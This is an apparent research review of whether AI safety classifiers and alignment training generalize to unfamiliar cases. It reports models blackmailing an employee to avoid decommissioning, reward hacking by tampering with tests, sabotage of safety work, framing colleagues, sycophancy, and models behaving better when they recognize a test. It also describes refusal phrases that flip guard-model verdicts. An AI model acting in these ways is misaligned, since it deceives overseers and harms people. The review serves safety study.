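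The test contains only unsafe prompts, so it can't show whether the classifier flags too many harmless ones. The fully trained model flagged 5.6% of a separate set of harmless but alarming prompts. Islam and Surdeanu don't give this figure for the model trained without the four topics, and that model may be more or less cautious.

The disinformation result is also weaker evidence of generalization than it appears, because WildGuardMix has a second topic for misinformation that causes material harm, and its examples stayed in the training data. This is much like holding out one variant of SQL injection and training on the rest.

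Testing on a different dataset lowered the model's score more than removing most topics from its training data did. The same model, trained on all of WildGuardMix, scored 86.9 on that dataset's own test and 55.3 on ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot. ToxicChat is a harder test, but a version of the model trained on it scored 68.7. A change of dataset also seems to have hurt VulnLLM-R's performance more than unseen weakness types did.

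### Harms that depend on a rule

Performance may have dropped most on copyright because the wording of copyright requests isn't obviously harmful. People who want to hurt someone often mention an injury or a weapon, and people planning a fraud may mention a victim or ask how to avoid getting caught. These cues also appear in requests about other crimes, so a classifier can learn them without examples of violence or fraud.

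By contrast, a request for the full text of a recent bestseller looks just like a request for the full text of *Pride and Prejudice*. The first is a problem only because the book is still under copyright. To tell the two apart, a classifier has to learn that copyright restricts such requests and which books it covers, and it can't learn either from examples about violence.

The words that LEG marks fit this explanation. Even with copyright examples in its training data, LEG marked words in copyright prompts with an F1 of only 47.7, compared with at least 67.6 on each of the other 13 topics. This suggests that the copyright prompts contained few telltale words.

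However, copyright is only one topic, and the training data may have contained no closely related topics. Researchers could separate the two explanations by holding out other harms that depend on a rule, such as defamation, where a sentence's legality may depend on whether it is true. They could also remove both misinformation topics at once. If the score on misinformation then fell sharply, that would suggest that related examples matter more than the wording.

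A new law or policy can make a new category of content unacceptable without any change in what people write. A classifier trained before the rule existed can't infer it from the text alone.

### Guard models that take a written rule

One solution is to give the guard model the rule along with the content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and then classify the content. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI developed the approach with an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement learning to match human experts' judgments on policy-labeling tasks.

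OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general-purpose models they were built from. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

These scores look low because the scoring is strict. If a test had ten policies and errors on them were independent, 93% accuracy on each would give an overall score of about 48%. The improvement over the original models suggests that training can make a model better at applying policies. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the test policies also appeared in training, so the result doesn't show how well the models handle new policies.

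The approach also has drawbacks. According to OpenAI, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some of the company's launches. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. This brings back the original problem, because an unfamiliar kind of harm that the small classifiers miss won't reach the model that could have applied the policy to it.

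### Shieldstral

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, use a much smaller model that answers a single yes-or-no question about the content, such as whether it promotes violence. The model has three billion parameters and writes no reasoning. Its score is

Score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the raw values the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. If z_yes is higher by 2, for example, the score is 0.88. Anything above 0.5 counts as a violation.

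Most of the 54.1 million training examples come from public datasets with different lists of categories. The researchers combined these datasets by turning every label into a question. They also paired harmful content with questions about categories it doesn't belong to, so that the right answer is "no". This trains the model to use the question, because a model that only checked whether content was unsafe would get these examples wrong.

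For another 4.4 million examples, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that each violated one category but not a closely related one. It also wrote one question about each category, so each text appears twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".

The test reverses this by keeping the question the same and changing the text. In one pair, the question is whether the text describes deliberate physical harm. One text does, while the other describes a kidnapping without physical violence. Both are unsafe, so flagging everything unsafe would give the wrong answer for the kidnapping.

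Calvi and colleagues drew up a separate list of 52 specific categories for this test, with different names and boundaries from the 73 in their training list. The table shows how successive versions did on the validation set. The paper doesn't report balanced accuracy, but it can be estimated from the other figures.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
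| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1 | about 69% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4 | about 72% |
| Final merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7 | about 87% |

F1 is misleading here. Before safety training, the model always answered "no" and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer was "yes" for the other 62.2%. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored an F1 of about 77, well above the version trained on public data.

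Training on the generated examples raised F1 by 23 points but balanced accuracy by only about three. The model caught nearly all the violations, but it also answered "yes" to about half of the items whose correct answer was "no". In the last step, the researchers blended the parameters of this version with those of the public-data version and a general-purpose model, which added about 15 points of balanced accuracy. The model may have learned useful distinctions from the generated data that its strong tendency to answer "yes" had hidden.

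On the final test set, which different language models wrote and checked, Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 94.1, but it is nearly seven times as large as Shieldstral and has to write out its reasoning.

Training a model on written rules doesn't guarantee that it will follow unfamiliar ones. When *UniGuard* (2026) added safety policies to a guard model's training data, its score on a benchmark with similar policies rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on two other benchmarks improved only slightly. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that an image guard model fine-tuned on one extreme policy called everything safe and scored 0% under all the other policies. Reinforcement learning on the same data generalized better. A model trained on a single policy can learn that policy's usual verdicts and ignore the text of the rule. Shieldstral's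 paired questions make this much harder.

### Renamed categories

Independent lists of harms tend to overlap, so a category with a new name may not be a new type of harm. Calvi and colleagues argue that Shieldstral can't have done well by memorizing its training categories, because no specific category in the test corresponds exactly to one in training. But they acknowledge that ten of the 12 broad categories in the test have counterparts in the training list. In their own comparison of the lists, all 12 have counterparts if we include drug crimes, which the training list puts under criminal activity.

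Some of the specific test categories are also almost the same as training categories under new names. For example, the training list has "Indiscriminate Weapons" and the test list has "WMDs" (weapons of mass destruction). Other categories differ more. The training list divides sexual content by how explicit it is, whereas the test list divides it by whether there is consent. A model that handles the second division has learned to divide a familiar subject in a new way. This is useful for a guard model, since many new rules require it, but it is different from recognizing a new kind of harm.

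The wording of the question may matter too. Shieldstral had an F1 of 92.2 on espionage and 95.3 on terrorism, but only 74.4 on the broader category of state security, which contains both. The model may apply a familiar concept more accurately than a broad heading.

Researchers could check for renamed categories by asking the model the closest training question about the test content. If a question about indiscriminate weapons produces the right answers for the "WMDs" category, that category isn't new to the model. They could also test the model on rules that have little to do with the usual harms, since lists of harms are less likely to contain close equivalents. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might want to find posts about cheating, or a review site reviews that look fake.

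Someone still has to write the rule, and they can't write one for a kind of harm nobody has noticed yet. A developer can then only ask the model a general question, such as whether the content is harmful, which is the same as the first task.

### Refusal phrases as a shortcut

Even when a category is truly new, a classifier can do well on it for the wrong reason. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined guard models that judge a chat model's response as well as the user's prompt. They first counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix.

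| Type of response | Labeled unharmful | Labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10,651 | 0 |
| Compliance | 2,294 | 8,341 |

A guard model could get 89% of these labels right by calling every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful. The imbalance probably arises because people building such datasets often use safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, to write the unharmful responses, and models without safety training to write the harmful ones. Only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train, another dataset in the study, are labeled harmful.

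A response can open with a refusal and then give dangerous instructions anyway. Feng and colleagues added refusal phrases such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. WildGuard-7B, which was trained on WildGuardMix, had caught 67.4% of the original responses. At least one of three refusal phrases, placed at the beginning, changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of all the harmful responses, or more than half of those it had caught. Three unrelated sentences, including one about the capital of France, changed the verdict for only 0.7%.

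This shortcut could easily be mistaken for transfer. Suppose researchers remove every example about fraud from the training data and then test the guard model on responses about fraud. If the safe responses are mostly refusals and the harmful ones are not, the model can score well without recognizing fraud. It can still learn the shortcut from the other topics, which all have the same pattern. LEG can't have used this shortcut because it judges only prompts, but prompts may contain other shortcuts.

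More varied training data may help. Another dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or offering an alternative. For two guard models trained on data from Aegis2, refusal phrases changed the verdict for 5.6% and 4.9% of harmful responses, close to the 5.3% and 3.6% for unrelated sentences. These models differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the data may not be the only reason for this result.

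Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining, by switching off a small set of internal components in seven guard models. Adding phrases to the start of a response then changed 3.4% of verdicts on average, down from 16.4%, and performance on unaltered responses stayed about the same. A held-out test could check for the shortcut by including harmful responses that begin with a refusal and safe responses that don't refuse.

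### Hate speech against unseen groups

A hate speech classifier may learn to associate the names of certain groups with hate, then flag harmless posts that mention them and miss attacks on other groups. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (2021) found that detection was worse for groups with fewer training examples, and that one leading model did especially badly on attacks against gay men and Black women.

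Researchers then began to test classifiers on posts about groups that were missing from the training data. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) resampled its datasets so that 30% of the posts in each were hateful, because the proportion of hateful posts also affects how well a classifier generalizes. Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, held out two groups, or two kinds of group, at a time.

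GetFair is designed to remove information about the group before the classifier makes its decision. A filter alters the internal representation of a post, and a second network predicts from the result which group the post is about. Training adjusts the filter to make those predictions wrong. The filter's settings depend on the meaning of the group's name, so GetFair can generate a filter for a group it has never trained on. It still requires information about which group a post mentions, and the datasets supplied this.

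| Dataset | Held out | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Muslims and white people | 73.7% | 0.73 |
| Jigsaw | Women and Black people | 77.8% | 0.77 |
| MHS | Religion and sexuality | 71.1% | 0.66 |
| MHS | Age and disability | 70.7% | 0.73 |

GetFair usually did better than five other methods designed to treat groups evenly. One of those methods had slightly more even error rates in one test, but it performed poorly across groups, with an accuracy of only 50%. The results show that GetFair can detect some hate against unseen groups, but not how much performance it loses by not training on them, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on all the groups.

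Hate speech can be unfamiliar in its wording as well as its target. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that classifiers that depend on particular slurs may miss hate expressed in other ways, and that language models tend to represent implicit hate much like harmless text. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) includes separate tests for unseen targets with familiar threats and insults, familiar targets with unseen threats and insults, and cases where both are unseen. A classifier that passes the first test but fails the second has learned to recognize familiar threats and insults but not new ones.

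Newer guard models still classify posts about some groups much better than posts about others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonaHate* that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 92.8 on posts about Christians but 63.5 on posts about straight people. To fill such gaps, they had eight language models write posts about 34 groups in the voices of many characters.

They then compared two ways of improving a small Qwen model on 12 groups where it did badly. Training on about 2,000 posts about the group in question raised the average F1 from 28.1 to 55.6. Training on about 67,000 posts about all 34 groups raised it to 79.9. For posts about men, the first method reached 41.1 and the second 84.5.

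The larger dataset is balanced, so it should also contain about 2,000 posts on each group. The extra 24 points therefore came from adding posts about other groups, which is good evidence of transfer to a group that already has some examples. But the group's own posts were still in the training data, so this isn't a held-out test. The small model also started with almost no ability to classify hate speech, and much of the benefit may have come from learning the task. Training on the other 33 groups alone would show how much of the improvement depends on having any examples of the group.

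## Alignment training tested in unfamiliar situations

Developers use alignment training to teach a model good general conduct, such as being honest and not harming someone to reach a goal. There is no list of conduct failures comparable to the catalogue of software weaknesses or the lists of harmful content. To test whether the training generalizes, developers put the model in situations unlike the training examples. Many of these tests involve agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools such as email to act on its own.

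### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that models from across the industry sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns from emails that a company is about to decommission it and that the employee in charge of the decommissioning is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, threatened to expose him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude 4's misbehavior mainly to a gap in its alignment training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They tried several ways to close the gap and measured the results with three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across these tests.

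The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas much like those in the test. Claude generated scenarios in which an AI could advance its goal unethically, for instance by sabotaging a competing AI's work, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not do so. Although every example showed the right action, the misbehavior rate fell only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as telling the AI to think carefully and respect rules, and removed those instructions before training. In the new responses, the AI still refused to misbehave, but it also tended to discuss the ethics of its choice. Training on these responses reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and a larger training set reduced it to about 1%.

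However, training on these cases didn't reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of situations. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such cases. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such cases. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the audit of the experimental models.

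### Advice, principles and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Sonnet 4 on chats in which the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one chat, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defenses affect without human approval. The model discusses the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior on the three tests |
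|---|---|---|
| None (original Sonnet 4) | none | 22% |
| Cases like the test, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Cases like the test, better reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar cases, with about 1/28 of the text. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the rate after advice training as zero, but a later comparison implies about 1%.) The model trained on advice also scored best overall for misconduct on the separate audit.

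The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, barely below the original. This resembles the result for secure code, where SecPI's training on reasoning transferred further than SafeCoder's training on the changed tokens.

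But the process that generated the advice started from a summary of the behavior that worried the researchers, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests. Many of the users were considering whether to break rules or get around oversight. The experiment therefore tested generalization to a new type of situation, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma and can act, but not to a new type of misconduct.

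Two other kinds of training data were even less like the test. One was documents about the constitution, written to look like blog posts, academic papers and other ordinary text. The other was fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many portrayed ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large mixture of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the table, because they cover only blackmail and the researchers started from a model without Sonnet 4's full training. In a smaller Claude model, the documents also improved results on a short version of the audit, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

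Even superficial variety helped a little. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary chats about harmful requests, the model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

### Why explanations may help

When training examples fit more than one rule, an explanation can indicate which one the developer intended. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained certain preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats expressing those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

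They then applied the method to dilemmas like Anthropic's. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, misbehaved 68% of the time at first and 5% after training on documents about a set of principles and then on chats that followed them. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, went from 54% to 7%. Training on chats with written reasoning but no documents left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively. With far more of these chats, Qwen3-32B came close to zero even without the documents. The principles also dealt directly with self-preservation, which the dilemmas test, so again the researchers knew which failure they were trying to prevent.

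OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which the effects of training mostly failed to carry over beyond multiple-choice questions. One copy of a model was trained on about 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, and another on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the first copy did best and the second did worst. But the two scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and on agentic tests neither differed significantly on average from a model trained on no such documents.

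One possible reason for the conflict is that OpenAI deliberately did no safety training after training on the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents without demonstrations of good behavior had a much smaller effect than the two together. OpenAI's documents also described particular choices by fictional AIs, whereas many of Anthropic's discussed principles. No experiment has yet varied these two factors separately.

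### Misconduct that spreads from insecure code

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can cause bad behavior in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this didn't happen when the code was secure or when the training data presented insecure code as educational, so the effect depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

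*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misconduct, while training on correct answers did not.

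The researchers then compared the model's internal activations before and after training. They found a feature, or direction in those activations, that was active in every misaligned model they examined, and they linked it to toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This suggests that the training changed the kind of character the model plays, rather than teaching it each form of misconduct separately.

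Most of these datasets were artificial and consistently bad. With data written by people, broad misconduct appeared only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Reward hacking

A model can also pick up bad behavior by itself during reinforcement learning. In reward hacking, it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check its program. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those hacks worked. At about the time the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

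After safety training on chat-style prompts, the model reportedly behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues described a similar gap in Claude 4 after chat-based training, which supports the general point. This isn't a replication, because they didn't trace Claude 4's failures to reward hacking.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes a remedy that worked, called inoculation prompting. Developers instruct the model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to misbehave later without the instruction. The hack then looks like obedience instead of cheating, much as the educational framing made insecure code look harmless. More varied safety training might also help with the agentic gap, since adding tools to chats had a small benefit. But Kutasov and colleagues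 don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in the first place.

The spread of misconduct from reward hacking is less consistent in other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models. When the prompt described the hacks and included an instruction not to use them, all four models still learned to use them. When information about the hacks came only from earlier training on documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

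Misconduct elsewhere varied a lot. One of the worst models misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average, but it framed a colleague in 65% of cases on one test and misbehaved in no more than 5.5% on any other test with published figures. If the average is the mean of six tests, as it appears to be, the framing test accounts for about 85% of it, so a high average can come mostly from one kind of misconduct. The researchers also trained models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled, and one of these also drifted slightly toward misconduct, so hacking may not explain the whole increase.

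### Whether good behavior spreads as widely

Emergent misalignment doesn't establish that a few good examples would make a model good in general, partly because good examples carry less information about the assistant giving them. An assistant that deliberately gives dangerous car advice is unusual, and malice is a simple explanation for it. Correct car advice could come from an assistant that is honest about everything, one that is honest only about cars, or one that behaves well only when someone is checking.

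The standard of success is also different. If a model misbehaves in 10% of unrelated situations after narrow training, researchers can reasonably say that misconduct has spread, but a model that still misbehaves that often after alignment training is not safe. The controls trained on correct advice do not show whether good behavior spreads too, because ordinary GPT-4o already behaved well on those questions and had little room to improve.

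Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misconduct caused by training on insecure code. But this restored the model's earlier behavior, which is probably easier than teaching it to behave well in situations it has never handled properly.

Jagadeesh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested directly whether good behavior spreads. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution about risks. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, this one did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. The rewards mattered more than the conversations, since rewarding general helpfulness instead of these traits produced no significant improvement in a related experiment with conversations on many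 subjects.

This is good evidence that desirable behavior can transfer between subjects. It is weaker evidence of transfer between kinds of failure, because a model rewarded for honesty about medicine is learning honesty, which tests of deception also measure. Some scores also remained low despite improving. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the score for good behavior rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. The version trained on many subjects also refused more everyday requests, 2.7% compared with 1.5%.

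In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open-weight model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the other models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a more pessimistic assessment from Anthropic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey bases this on efforts to shape Claude's character, which have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Some details in *Teaching Claude Why* are consistent with this. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in the research dilemma when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what it thinks than when asked what Claude thinks, as if the training were partly tied to the name.

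Lindsey's judgment is compatible with the success of the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues arrived at that dataset after trying many variants, several of which barely helped. Alignment training can generalize well, but developers can't assume that it will with a given dataset.

### How far the comparison with software holds

Some misconduct, such as cheating on the impossible coding tasks, is as easy to verify as a successful attack on a program. But most tests of conduct rely on a language model to judge the answers, and its standards affect the result. Golechha and colleagues had to correct earlier tests that counted gibberish, confusion and academic discussion as misaligned.

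The lack of agreed categories is a bigger problem. A researcher can look up whether two weaknesses share a parent in the CWE catalogue, but no similar catalogue shows how closely blackmail is related to cheating on a coding test. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many alignment tests across OpenAI's models and found an average correlation of only 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but a good score on one only weakly predicts good scores on most of the others. "Unfamiliar" can therefore mean a new subject, a new format or a new kind of misconduct, and most of the successful experiments changed the subject or format.

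In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and in longer audits, but the agents could only improve what a benchmark already measured. Other failures are hard to anticipate. For example, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans.

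Earlier training matters in both fields, but it can help in one and hurt in the other. Text about SQL injection mostly explains how to avoid it, whereas text about AI includes many stories in which machines turn on people. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude reverted to behavior from such stories when its alignment training didn't cover a situation. The Claude models in their experiments had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so they couldn't have memorized it, though their training data surely included text about blackmail. In the OpenAI experiment, however, documents about misbehaving AIs had no lasting bad effect, which gives some reason to doubt the influence of stories.

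The last difference is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. A code model could also take more care when a task looks like a security exercise, but the program it writes can still be attacked and inspected afterwards. A good decision in a fictional dilemma shows little if the model would decide differently in a real one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same work, the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Training on similar dilemmas is another possible cause. The two could be connected, because a model that has seen thousands of staged dilemmas may learn to recognize them. Such a model would fail mainly in situations the tests don't cover.

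After Claude models attacked real computer systems, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behavior, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for catching such problems. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

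Testing on real conversations makes it harder for a model to tell that it is in a test. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran 53 tests on the model trained on many subjects, and 16 of these drew on real users' data. The model beat the comparison model on 14 of the 16, by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points across all 53. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to realistic requests. The smaller gain could mean that the model behaved better when a test was obvious, but the real conversations may also have covered different failures or left less room to improve.
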